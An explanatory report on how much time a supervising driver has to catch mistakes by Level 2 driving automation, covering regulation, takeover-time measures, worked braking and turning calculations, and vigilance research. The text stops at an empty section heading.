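# Driver attention and takeover time in supervised partial automation, on highways and in cities

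## What a supervising driver has to do

Partial driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes a car continuously while a human driver watches the road and corrects the car's mistakes. Carmakers sell it under names such as Autopilot, BlueCruise, Super Cruise and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The supervising driver is responsible for the whole trip, including long stretches when the car needs no help, and has to be ready to brake or steer at any moment.

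SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sets out the usual six-level scale for such systems. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) describes the levels as follows. At Level 0 the human does everything. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, the car controls both at once and the driver has to stay engaged. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car handles the whole driving task under certain conditions, and the driver has to be ready to step in. At Level 4 the car needs no human help within a particular environment, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

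For the driver, the biggest step on that list is from Level 2 to Level 3, because the automation takes over the job of watching the road. As Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) explain in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, the driver may then do something else, and the car issues a takeover request (a warning that the driver must resume control) when it needs help.

A Level 2 driver is not guaranteed a warning before having to take over. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the carmakers' group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, says the driver must always be ready to take control "with or without warning". In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman writes that the automation isn't required to give a warning, and that the driver is supposed to notice the problem and intervene.

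European rules require somewhat more. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the approval rule for Level 2 systems from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a car that detects it has left its design conditions to stop assisting and notify the driver at once. But the system only "shall aim to" detect those conditions, a phrase UNECE reserves for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. If a manufacturer declares a limit that its system cannot detect, it must document the limit and justify to the approval authority why the system can still operate safely. So even in Europe, the driver can count on a warning only for problems the car has detected.

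The remaining cases are unannounced failures, in which the system makes an error but still shows itself as active and gives no warning. UNECE defines "active" as a mode in which the system "considers itself to be within its system boundaries". The dashboard symbol therefore shows the car's own estimate of whether it is within those boundaries, and that estimate doesn't change when the cameras miss a stopped lorry.

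The level also doesn't measure how good the car is. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence dashboard for its European application, classes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as Level 2 because of the intended split of responsibility, regardless of what the technology can do. Koopman reads the definition the same way and worries that an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable in practice from a robotaxi, while the human would still have to catch its mistakes.

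### The steps of a takeover

Zhang and colleagues break a takeover into perceiving a signal, processing it, choosing a response, returning hands and feet to the controls, and steering or braking. These steps fit a driver who has just heard a takeover request. Without a request, the driver must also recognize the need to take over.

When a car on a motorway approaches a stationary queue that its system has missed, the driver has to be looking at the road and then recognise that the cars ahead are standing still, not just slowing down. The driver also has to judge that the car is not going to brake, which a takeover request would have made unnecessary. This is hard because a car that has missed the queue behaves exactly like one that has detected it until the point where a working system would start to slow down. The driver has no evidence of a failure until the car passes that point without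 slowing.

A cautious driver will brake early, before they can judge how the system is responding. But a driver who does this at every traffic queue is controlling the speed by hand again and gets little benefit from the system.

After judging the situation, the driver decides whether to brake or, if the next lane is free, to swerve, and then moves a foot from the floor to the pedal or hands to the wheel. The driver then has to brake or steer well enough to avoid the queue. Most experimenters count the takeover as finished at even a light touch on the brake, although the car may still hit the queue. Researchers also time some of the earlier steps separately, such as when the driver's eyes reach the road or hands reach the wheel.

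### Five ways to count the seconds

The literature uses several measures of time that are easy to mix up. Suppose the car is approaching a stationary queue at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) and traffic fills the next lane, so only braking can help. The car's stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. If the system normally brakes gently for a queue, at 3 m/s², it has to begin 150 metres away. If the driver can brake hard, at 8 m/s², they can begin as late as 56 metres away. Both decelerations are assumed for this example.

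| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | At any moment one picks | At impact, if the closing speed stays the same | 5.0 s at 150 m, 1.9 s at 56 m |
| Time available | When an attentive driver could see that the car is failing | At the last moment when braking or steering still prevents a crash | 3.1 s, from 150 m to 56 m |
| Takeover time | At the takeover request or the onset of the hazard | At the driver's first steering or braking action | Depends on the driver |
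| Time budget | At the takeover request | When the car would reach the hazard | None, because the car makes no request |

Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, so it describes the situation on the road but not the driver. Whether supervision can work depends on the time available, and takeover time is the part of it that the driver uses to take control.

A driver who touches the brake 2 seconds after the 150-metre point has 90 metres left and needs a deceleration of 5 m/s² to stop. That is firm but feasible, and it is also the threshold in UNECE's definition of an imminent collision, one that braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid. A driver who takes 4 seconds has 30 metres left and, even braking at 8 m/s², reaches the queue at about 74 km/h. This driver took over before the impact but too late to prevent it, and the takeover time might still look acceptable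 in a table of results.

In experiments with takeover requests, the time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the obstacle. If a Level 3 car had issued a takeover request 210 metres before the queue, its driver would have had a time budget of 7 seconds. Braking that starts in the last 1.9 seconds is too late to prevent the crash, so the driver would have had about 5 seconds to start braking. A 7-second budget in a simulator therefore doesn't mean that a driver on the road would have that long to respond.

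Measured takeover time also depends on what the experimenter counts as the "onset of the hazard". If the queue comes into view at 300 metres and the driver brakes at 90, timing from when the queue appears gives 7 seconds, while timing from when the car fails to slow down gives 2 seconds for the same driver response. Comparisons between studies of unannounced failures depend heavily on this choice.

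The fifth measure, perception-response time, is closely related to takeover time. Koopman uses this older term for the time between when someone could perceive a situation and when they start to respond. He puts it at a fraction of a second at best, and thinks it can easily reach tens of seconds in complex situations that require thought.

### Highway systems and city systems

UNECE defines a highway as a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and physically separates the two directions of traffic. On such a road a car has to keep its lane, keep its distance and sometimes change lanes. On other roads it also has to deal with traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians and oncoming cars, and make unprotected left turns. Where traffic keeps to the right, an unprotected left turn crosses the path of oncoming traffic without a green arrow, so the car must yield.

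Several of the best-known Level 2 products are intended only for the easier task. In March 2026, the Department for Transport named Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as systems that centre the car in its lane and adapt its speed on specific roads such as motorways. BMW and Ford hold European approvals for hands-free driving on motorways, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* (late November 2026). However, naming a road type in the owner's manual does not prevent drivers from using a system elsewhere. Koopman points to numerous severe crashes in which drivers had left a system on outside the conditions its maker intended, and he wants cars to block the system from engaging there.

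FSD (Supervised) works on highways and in cities. Tesla lists lane changes, merges, highway exits, traffic controls, roundabouts and turns at intersections among its functions. Before the European approvals, the company offered it in the United States, Canada, Mexico, China, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Tesla reports that customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with it in 2025, including more than 700 million miles on roads other than highways in North America alone.

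The regulatory status of Tesla's system in Europe was unsettled at the start of December 2026. The Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved it in April, and Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in October. Italy became the twelfth EU country to allow it on 20 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country* (2026). Germany, France and Spain had not allowed it. A committee of experts from all 27 member states was due to consider EU-wide approval on 15 December, after a postponement. A rejection would also void the national approvals, according to Grassi's *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre encore*.

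Accounts differ on whether drivers in Europe must keep their hands on the wheel. The Italian transport ministry expects them to do so at all times while the car drives through cities and crosses junctions, according to unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026). TechCentral.ie describes the version that the Dutch approved as hands off, eyes on.

The general UN rule is moving the same way. UNECE's 2024 text left blank the paragraph on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. In June 2026 a UN committee adopted a further series of amendments, listed in UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). They allow such manoeuvres with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all roads, including in cities, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a critical statement by the European Transport Safety Council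 (ETSC). Norway's delegate also worried that the changes may bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to the session reports in UNECE's *UN R171* (2026).

City features also change what the supervising driver has to watch for. A driver whose car never responds to traffic lights knows to stop at every red one, but a driver whose car stops at nearly all of them has to watch for the rare one it will miss, without knowing which. Koopman thinks the car that stops at most lights is arguably more dangerous.

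### Watching, and having time

Carmakers use driver monitoring systems to try to keep drivers attentive. A camera in the cabin tracks the driver's eyes and head, or a sensor in the steering wheel checks for hands, and the car issues increasingly urgent warnings when the driver seems inattentive. If the driver keeps ignoring the warnings, Tesla's system brings the car to a complete stop in a controlled way.

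These warnings concern only the driver, not the road. In the queue example, a driver with eyes forward and hands on the wheel would get no warning. UNECE also acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving.

The evidence has to show whether the driver is watching and, if so, whether there is time to act. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to the other. On the first, Koopman gives the hypothetical case of a driver whose car runs every second stop sign and who will therefore be ready at each one. If the car instead stops correctly 999 times, Koopman doubts that anyone will brake quickly when it fails to stop at the thousandth sign. The second question depends partly on speeds, distances and sight lines, which may leave too little time even for a driver who never looks away.

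Research lags somewhat behind the products. The Department for Transport's review of 59 academic studies of Level 2 systems cautions policymakers against relying too heavily on those studies when judging newer cars that start manoeuvres on their own.

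## How much time each road situation leaves

The time a supervising driver has to step in depends on where the car is and what it does wrong. The times in this section are estimates calculated from simple mechanics, not measurements. They assume a dry, level road, a driver who is already watching, and no automatic emergency braking.

### A car that should brake and does not

In the earlier queue example, the time available was the time the failing car took to get from the point where normal braking should begin to the last point where hard braking still works. The same calculation applies to a red light or anything else the car has to stop for. With speed v, normal braking a_c and hard braking a_h, the two points lie v²/(2a_c) and v²/(2a_h) away, and dividing the distance between them by v gives the time available:

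t = (v/2) × (1/a_c − 1/a_h)

Data from real emergencies suggest a slightly lower figure for hard braking than the 8 m/s² in the queue example. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025), in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, looked at crashes and near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,400 American drivers on their own trips. In those events, drivers on urban and low-speed roads braked at about 7 m/s² (22.8 ft/s²) on average. The 2.5 m/s² figure for normal braking is an assumption.

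| Speed | Normal braking starts | Last point for hard braking | Time available to a supervising driver | Time available to a manual driver, at minimum sight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mph (113 km/h) | 196 m | 70 m | 4.0 s | 4.9 s |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 81 m | 29 m | 2.6 s | 4.0 s |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 49 m | 17 m | 2.0 s | 3.8 s |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 25 m | 9 m | 1.4 s | 3.4 s |

Both braking distances grow with the square of the speed, but a faster car covers a given distance in less time, so the time available grows only in proportion to speed. A driver at 70 mph therefore has twice as much time as one at 35 mph.

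The last column shows how much time a manual driver has if they can respond as soon as the obstacle comes into view. US engineers try to design roads so that drivers can see far enough ahead to stop. According to the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), the usual rule allows 2.5 seconds to react and then braking at 3.4 m/s². Both values come from AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials. TxDOT, the Texas transportation department, uses them to calculate a stopping sight distance of 730 feet (223 metres) at 70 mph and 250 feet (76 metres) at 35 mph. A manual driver at 35 mph who can see exactly 250 feet ahead has 3.8 seconds before even hard braking comes too late.

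The supervising driver sees the obstacle at the same moment as the manual driver but, as in the queue example, has to wait to see whether the car brakes when it normally would. This wait takes up less than a fifth of the time available to the manual driver at 70 mph, and nearly half at 35 mph.

Even then the failure is hard to notice. Half a second into normal braking, a working car is only 1.25 m/s slower than one that has failed to brake, and about 30 centimetres behind it. The driver can't see that difference through the windscreen, but can notice that the slight pull against the seat belt hasn't come.

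The time left to the driver is sensitive to both the system's braking rate and the driver's. Traffic engineers often treat 10 ft/s² (about 3 m/s²) as comfortable braking. A system that brakes that firmly starts later and leaves the driver 28% less time, so that 1.5 seconds remain at 35 mph. Savolainen and colleagues found that the gentlest tenth of drivers on rural and high-speed roads braked at 11.8 ft/s² (about 3.6 m/s²) or less. Such a driver has at most 1.9 seconds at 70 mph, which is less than an average driver has at 35 mph. On a surface with poor grip, where the National Academies give a mean of 4.2 m/s² for emergency braking, the time left falls from 4.0 seconds to 2.5.

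Reaction times from road engineering give a first idea of whether these windows are long enough. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) puts normal reaction times at 0.75 to 1.5 seconds and notes that the 2.5 seconds in the design rule is more than the 90th-percentile driver needs. In the crashes and near-crashes that Savolainen and colleagues analysed, the mean reaction time was 1.3 seconds and the 90th percentile was 2.2 seconds, which they propose as the new design value. These figures are all for people driving themselves. Whether supervising drivers react as fast has to be tested in experiments. Even if they do, more than one in ten would brake too late at 35 mph, and many more at 25 mph.

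### Highway cruising

Four seconds is about the best case for a stationary queue on a highway, and it requires a clear view from at least 196 metres away. If the queue is behind a crest on a road with the minimum sight distance, then once it comes into view, the driver has less than a second to recognise that the cars are not moving before normal braking should begin.

According to National Academies guidelines, most drivers using low beams at night at about 60 km/h or faster are too close to stop by the time they can make out an unexpected dark, low-contrast obstacle. The guidelines put reaction time at 1.6 seconds in good visibility and 5 seconds or more in poor visibility. At 70 mph, 5 seconds is longer than the total time available.

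A free lane can give the driver more time. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019) notes that evasive manoeuvres often involve less risk than stopping. Moving 2 metres sideways and straightening up takes about 1.4 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². At 70 mph, the driver can start to swerve 44 metres from the queue, whereas braking would have to start at 70 metres. This gives the driver 4.8 seconds in all. At 35 mph, the same swerve takes 22 metres, which is more than hard braking takes, so swerving gives the driver no extra time.

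Steering faults leave much less time. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres on either side. If it starts to drift with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², it reaches the lane line after √(2 × 0.9 / 1), or 1.3 seconds. To stay in the lane, the driver has to start correcting within about 1.2 seconds, assuming a firm correction of 3 m/s². After half a second, when a quick driver might already be responding, the car has moved only about 13 centimetres sideways.

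A car can leave its lane this quickly without a violent swerve, for example by carrying straight on at 70 mph where the road bends with a radius of about 980 metres. If a car of the same width is travelling in the middle of the next lane, the two touch after 1.9 seconds. If that lane is empty, the driver has longer. Koopman argues that sudden swerves which an ordinary driver can't correct in time are design defects, and that nobody should blame the supervising driver for them.

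When the car ahead brakes hard, the driver behind has roughly the following gap, measured in seconds, to start braking. If two cars travel 1.5 seconds apart at the same speed and can brake equally hard, a rear driver who brakes 1.5 seconds after the front one starts braking at the same spot on the road and stops just short of the car ahead. This is true at any speed. But the time starts when the brake lights ahead come on, and a supervising driver uses some of it waiting to see whether their own car will respond. There is even less time if the front car brakes harder than the rear one. At 70 mph with a 1.5-second gap, the driver has only 0.6 seconds if the front car brakes at 7 m/s² and the rear one at 5 m/s².

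So highway drivers have ample time to respond to a stationary obstacle in plain view, but little time for most other hazards. Mistakes at highway speed also do more harm, because crash energy grows with the square of speed. A car that hits a queue at 70 mph without braking carries four times the energy of one at 35 mph. Late braking narrows the difference. A driver who brakes one second after the last moment that would have avoided a crash hits the obstacle at about 47 mph when starting from 70 mph, and at about 33 mph when starting from 35 mph, because the slower car has almost no road left in which to slow down.

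### Stoplights

Of the 42,514 people who died in traffic in the United States in 2022, the latest year in FHWA's *About Intersection Safety*, 12,036 died in crashes that involved an intersection. Crashes at signals killed 4,204 people, including 1,272 in crashes that involved red-light running. These figures cover all traffic and don't isolate partial automation, but they show how often someone is in the way when a driver makes a mistake at an intersection.

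A light that has been red for some time is the simplest case, because the car should stop at a line the driver can see. The formula gives the driver 2.6 seconds at 45 mph, 2.0 at 35 and 1.4 at 25. Stopping slightly past the line may still prevent a collision. If the nearest cross lane begins 5 metres past the line, the driver gains 0.3 seconds at 35 mph, but the crosswalk usually lies within those 5 metres.

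Drivers also have more to look at and sort through in a city than on an empty motorway. AASHTO publishes a longer "decision sight distance" for places where drivers have to spot and interpret something unexpected in cluttered surroundings. It allows 3.0 seconds before braking to a stop on a rural road and 9.1 seconds on an urban one. These are generous design values, not typical reaction times. By these values, drivers need about three times as long in the city as in the country, yet a supervising driver has half as much time at 35 mph as at 70.

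In an older edition of its policy, AASHTO (1994) also gave a reason to expect faster reactions in town. It wrote that a driver on an urban street, faced with parked vehicles, driveways and cross streets, is likely to be more alert than the same driver on a limited-access road. The remark is about people driving by hand, and may not apply to those watching a system deal with the parked vehicles for them.

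#### When the light turns yellow

Engineers time the yellow so that no driver gets caught between stopping and going. ADOT's *Traffic Engineering Guidelines and Processes* (2018), from Arizona's transportation department, uses the formula of the Institute of Transportation Engineers (ITE). On a level road it is

Y = t + v/(2a)

where t is the reaction time, v the approach speed and a the deceleration. With ADOT's values of 1 second and 10 ft/s², a 35-mph approach gets 3.6 seconds of yellow. ADOT recommends a range of 3 to 6 seconds.

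The University of Idaho's *The Theoretical Basis of the Yellow and Red Clearance Intervals* calculates that a driver at 35 mph needs 184 feet (56 metres) to react and stop comfortably. Drivers further away than that when the yellow appears should stop, while closer drivers should continue. At constant speed, a car covers 56 metres in the 3.6 seconds of yellow, so the closer drivers cross the line before the red.

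Suppose the car is just over 56 metres from the line when the light turns yellow, and it drives on anyway. Hard braking can still stop it at the line until it is 17 metres away, about 2.5 seconds after the yellow appears. But even a car that responds correctly can take up to a second to start braking, so the driver can be sure that something is wrong only in the last 1.5 seconds.

In practice the driver can hardly be sure whether to drive on. Driving on is right at 50 metres from the line and wrong at 60, and the car covers the difference in about 0.6 seconds. If a gently braking system takes a second to respond and never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², it needs 65 metres to stop but can clear the line within the yellow only from 56. In the 9 metres between, it can do neither. The National Academies call such a stretch a dilemma zone. A driver who sees the car hesitate there has to choose whether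 to brake or drive on.

Longer yellow lights would give the supervising driver more time, but FHWA warns that too long a yellow leads drivers to treat it as part of the green. Engineers do allow extra time where cars must slow for a turn. The Baltimore Metropolitan Council's *Summary of Guidelines for Determining TS Change Clearance Intervals by ITE* sets out a newer ITE formula that gives a yellow of about 4.7 seconds for a car slowing from 35 to 20 mph.

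A mistake at a yellow light is also less dangerous than running a light that has been red for some time. After the yellow, engineers usually keep all directions red long enough for the last car to cross, which takes 1.2 seconds for a 20-foot car in a 40-foot intersection at 35 mph. A car that reaches the line just as the yellow ends therefore clears the intersection before cross traffic gets a green light. A car that runs the red later may enter when cross traffic already has a green.

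#### When the car starts on red

A waiting car can also set off on its own while the light is still red. Suppose its front is 5 metres from the nearest cross lane and it accelerates at 2 m/s². It reaches the lane after 2.2 seconds, but because it needs some distance to stop, the driver has about 2.0 seconds to start braking. If a pedestrian is on the crosswalk 2 metres ahead, the driver has only 1.2 seconds.

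This failure is easier to notice than a failure to brake, because a car moving under a red light is plainly wrong. But the driver has to be looking at the light, and one who looked away while waiting may assume the car is moving because the light has turned green.

### Stop signs

A car that drives straight through a stop sign leaves the driver as much time as one that runs a red light, 2.0 seconds at 35 mph and 1.4 seconds at 25 mph. But the driver knows less about what other traffic will do. A red light usually has a matching phase for cross traffic, and the driver can see when it ends. Stop signs have no phases, and where only the minor road has one, cars on the major road don't stop, so the supervising driver has to look to see whether any are coming.

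TxDOT's *Intersection Sight Distance*, which follows AASHTO, allows a stopped car 6.5 seconds to cross a two-lane road and 7.5 seconds to turn left onto it, plus half a second for each extra lane. At 45 mph, a car on the major road covers 151 metres in 7.5 seconds. A supervising driver therefore has to check about 150 metres of the major road before trusting the system's decision to pull out.

At many corners, walls, slopes and landscaping block such a view from the stop line. FHWA notes that crossing takes longer where roads meet at a slant, because there is more pavement to cross. Drivers deal with poor views by creeping forward, and the National Academies count a slow advance into the crosswalk as a normal step in a turn. A supervising driver can't easily tell this creeping from the start of a mistaken pull-out. If the car sets off from 5 metres away, the driver has 2.0 seconds, as at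 the red light. If it first creeps forward 3 metres and then starts suddenly, the driver has 1.2 seconds.

At all-way stops, TxDOT's only sight requirement is that the driver of the first stopped car on each approach can see the first stopped car on every other approach. It doesn't require enough visibility for a car that arrives at 35 mph and keeps going. If a system misses the sign, the supervising driver and the driver on the cross street may not see each other until it's too late for either to avoid a crash.

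Errors are also hard to identify at a stop sign. A stopped car has to start again at some point, so movement alone doesn't show that it has made an error. Before the car starts moving, the driver has to judge whether it is a good moment to go.

### Unprotected left turns

Left turns across oncoming traffic combine all of these problems. *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010) covers US crashes from 2005 to 2007 that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and in which at least one light passenger vehicle needed towing. In 36% of them, the critical event was a left turn, a crossing or a right turn at an intersection. According to the law firm Sweet James, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) attributes 22% of crashes to left turns and 1.2% to right turns. These figures are second-hand, but they add up to less than Choi's 36%.

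Qin (2021) chose the permissive left turn for a dissertation on Level 3 takeovers, *Preparing to Resume a Permissive Left-Turn Task*, because the driver has to both select a gap and work out the signal phase. The National Academies warn that some drivers wrongly believe a round green light gives them priority. Left-turn crashes fell by 15 to 50% where road authorities replaced the round green light with a flashing yellow arrow.

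#### Judging the gap

For a car turning left from a standstill across one oncoming lane, TxDOT designs for a gap of 5.5 seconds and adds half a second for each additional lane. The gap is the time between the rear of one oncoming car passing and the front of the next arriving. At 45 mph, a 5.5-second gap is 111 metres of empty road.

The turn itself takes much of that time. A car that waits 3 metres from the oncoming lane has to travel those 3 metres, the 3.6 metres of the lane and its own length of 4.8 metres before its rear is clear. At 1.46 m/s², the average acceleration that the National Academies report for cars turning at stop signs, this takes 4.0 seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds of a 5.5-second gap. *Comparison of safety and kinematic patterns of automated vehicles turning left* (Junghans, Krauns and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which drivers missed the oncoming car by 2.26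 seconds when comfortable and by about 1.50 seconds when hurried. A 5.5-second gap is therefore enough, but it leaves only about the margin of a hurried driver.

Drivers disagree about how long a gap in traffic is enough. Junghans and colleagues cite one study in which acceptable gaps ranged from 3 to 12 seconds. In another, a simulation study, half the drivers turned at a gap of about 5 seconds, and this threshold fell to about 4 seconds after drivers had rejected 15 gaps. A supervising driver's discomfort with a gap therefore doesn't prove that the car has misjudged it.

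People also misjudge oncoming traffic. According to the National Academies, observers underestimate an oncoming car's arrival time by 20 to 40%, which errs on the side of caution. But in one study the car's distance predicted drivers' decisions better than its speed, so drivers may accept gaps that are too short when traffic is fast. A 1994 analysis cited in the guidelines attributed 30 to 36% of left-turn crashes to misjudged gaps or speeds. In another 23 to 26%, the driver looked but didn't see the oncoming traffic.

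Choi found a different mix of causes for intersection crashes in general. Among crashes attributed to drivers, inadequate surveillance accounted for 44.1%, a turn with an obstructed view for 7.8% and a misjudged gap or speed for only 5.5%. The difference is probably partly because Choi counted a wider range of manoeuvres. In both analyses, failing to see the other vehicle is a leading cause, and a supervising driver looking from the same seat can also miss it.

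When a car is turning left, oncoming cars waiting to turn left can hide the through traffic behind them. However carefully the supervising driver is watching, they can't start reacting to a hidden car until it comes into view. Engineers can shift the turn lanes sideways so that drivers see past each other. Where Wisconsin shifted them by a large amount, left-turn crashes fell by 38%, according to the National Academies. Smaller shifts in Florida and Nebraska had little or no effect on total crashes.

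The driver also has to check the crosswalk on the street the car is turning into. Pedestrians often cross there while the left-turning car has a green light. They are to the left and the oncoming cars are straight ahead, so the driver can't watch both at once.

#### Braking or accelerating

Suppose the car rolls towards the turn at 5 m/s (11 mph) and should yield but doesn't. When it is 6 metres from the oncoming lane, an attentive driver could see that it isn't slowing. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes 1.8 metres, so the driver has 4.2 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, to start braking and still stop short of the lane. If the car starts from rest 3 metres away and accelerates at 2 m/s², the driver has about 1.5 seconds.

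Late braking in a left turn can make matters worse by stopping the car in the oncoming lane, whereas in the situations above it at least reduces the speed of impact. If the driver of the rolling car brakes 1.5 seconds after the 6-metre point, the car's nose is already 1.5 metres inside the oncoming lane. The car stops with its nose 3.3 metres inside, blocking nearly the whole lane. An oncoming car at 35 mph that was 3 seconds away when the turning car reached the 6-metre point is 23 metres away when the turning driver brakes. The oncoming driver needs 17 metres to brake to a stop, which leaves about 0.4 seconds to react.

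The driver might have avoided the oncoming car by accelerating. From the same position, at 2 m/s², the driver's car clears the lane in another 1.1 seconds, about 0.4 seconds before the oncoming car arrives. By then the front of the driver's car is a car's length past the lane, about where the crosswalk lies, so accelerating would endanger anyone crossing.

The supervising driver has to choose between braking and continuing, and the right choice changes within about a second. Early in the turn the driver should brake, but once the car is well into the lane it is usually better to keep going, provided the crosswalk is empty. The supervising driver has to decide this after the car has started a turn that the system planned, while a driver turning by hand would have decided most of it before setting off.

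Other road users often compensate for a bad turn. The National Academies report that when a car at a stop sign turned into a gap of less than 10 seconds, oncoming drivers cut their speed by a median of 31%. Slowing down can prevent a near miss, but only if the oncoming driver sees the turning car in time. If a van blocks the turning driver's view of the oncoming car, it also blocks the oncoming driver's view.

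### Acting before the car fails

All these times assume that the driver waits for evidence of a failure. Arguably, good drivers instead see a red light from far away, move a foot to the brake and act before the last moment.

In track tests from 1997 that Savolainen and colleagues list, drivers took an average of 0.99 seconds to brake for an unexpected object and 0.59 seconds for an expected one. The 0.4-second difference is a fifth of the time available at 35 mph. A driver who holds a foot over the brake pedal gets this benefit without interfering with the system.

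Drivers gain time by braking before the car does, but they sometimes take over needlessly, because systems don't always start braking at the same spot. Suppose a system stops for red lights from 35 mph by braking at between 2 and 3 m/s², depending on traffic. It then starts to brake between 61 and 41 metres from the line; for simplicity, assume every starting point in that range is equally likely. A driver who steps in at 61 metres has 2.8 seconds left but takes over needlessly at practically every light. A driver who waits until 49 metres has 2.0 seconds left and takes over needlessly at 40% of lights. To never take over from a working system, a driver must wait until 41 metres, which leaves 1.5 seconds.

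If the system misses one red light in a thousand (the failure rate in Koopman's stop-sign example) and the driver meets ten red lights a day, the middle policy produces about one useful takeover every hundred days and about 400 needless ones over the same period.

Needless takeovers also carry risks. Braking early at a light may surprise the driver behind, and braking needlessly halfway through a left turn can leave the car stopped in the oncoming lane. The safest time to overrule a left turn is before the car moves, which means the driver has to choose the gap. About half the drivers in the simulation study would have waited for a gap longer than 5 seconds, so many would overrule a system that reliably turns into 5-second gaps. Drivers can't anticipate a steering fault on a straight road, so they can only keep both hands on the wheel.

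### The situations side by side

The times below assume hard braking at 7 m/s² and, where a working car would slow down, normal braking at 2.5 m/s². The yellow-light case instead uses the ITE value of 10 ft/s². For turns and starts from rest, the available time ends when the driver can no longer keep the car out of the conflicting lane.

| Situation | Failure and main assumptions | Clock starts | Time available |
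|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 70 mph | No braking for a stationary queue in plain view | 196 m from the queue | 4.0 s |
| Highway, 70 mph | Drift at 1 m/s², 0.9 m from the lane line | When the drift begins | 1.3 s to the line, 1.2 s to stay in the lane |
| Highway, any speed | No response when the car ahead brakes hard, 1.5 s following gap, equal braking | When the car ahead brakes | At most 1.5 s |
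| Stoplight | No braking for a standing red | When normal braking should begin | 2.6 s at 45 mph, 2.0 s at 35, 1.4 s at 25 |
| Stoplight, 35 mph | No braking for a new yellow, car 56 m from the line | When braking should begin, 1 s into the yellow | 1.5 s |
| Stoplight | Start from rest on red at 2 m/s², 5 m from the cross lane | When the car moves | 2.0 s |
| Stop sign | No braking for the sign | When normal braking should begin | 2.0 s at 35 mph, 1.4 s at 25 |
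| Stop sign | Start into a gap that is too short at 2 m/s², 5 m from the cross lane | When the car moves | 2.0 s, or 1.2 s after creeping forward 3 m |
| Unprotected left turn | Rolling at 5 m/s without yielding | 6 m from the oncoming lane | 0.8 s |
| Unprotected left turn | Start from rest at 2 m/s² into a gap that is too short | 3 m from the oncoming lane | 1.5 s |

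## Why people stop watching a reliable machine

All the times in the previous section apply to a driver who is already watching when the car makes its mistake. Decades before carmakers sold partial automation, psychologists had reason to doubt that people would keep watching a reliable machine. Their evidence comes mostly from radar screens, control rooms and flight simulators, so it can suggest how a supervising driver will behave but can't prove it.

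### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. The observers were trained and motivated, but they missed more and more signals as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his experiments, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

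People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In many experiments, at least half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes and it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, so an ordinary commute is long enough for this to happen.

Mackworth also looked for remedies. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

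What declines is less clear. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell a signal from background from the willingness to report one. If H is the share of real signals that an observer reports and F the share of non-signals they report by mistake, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose H falls from 84% to 50% during a watch while F falls from 16% to 2%. Sensitivity stays at about 2. The observer can still tell the difference but now wants more evidence before reporting anything.

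Klein and Feltmate find that such a shift explains much of the decrement, and that an apparent loss of sensitivity can be a statistical artefact when observers make hardly any false alarms from the start. They don't rule out a real loss in some tasks. Observers may also have short lapses of attention, when they look away or daydream. When researchers reanalysed one large data set to allow for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses rather than for a loss of sensitivity.

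In a car, these would be different failures, though in both the driver may have their eyes on the road. A driver who wants more evidence looks at the stationary queue and waits too long before deciding that the car isn't going to brake, while a driver whose mind has wandered may not register the queue at all.

Mackworth's task was also harder in some ways than a driver's. His signals were brief and easy to miss, while a queue is large and stays in view, and experimenters have found that stronger and longer signals lessen the decline. The National Academies chapter also describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which the decline appeared only in tasks that took deliberate effort, not in tasks people had practised until they became automatic. Experienced drivers brake for brake lights automatically, but judging whether their car is about to brake by itself takes deliberate effort, at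 least for a new owner. The decline seen in the laboratory may therefore apply better to that judgement than to seeing the hazard.

### Bainbridge's ironies

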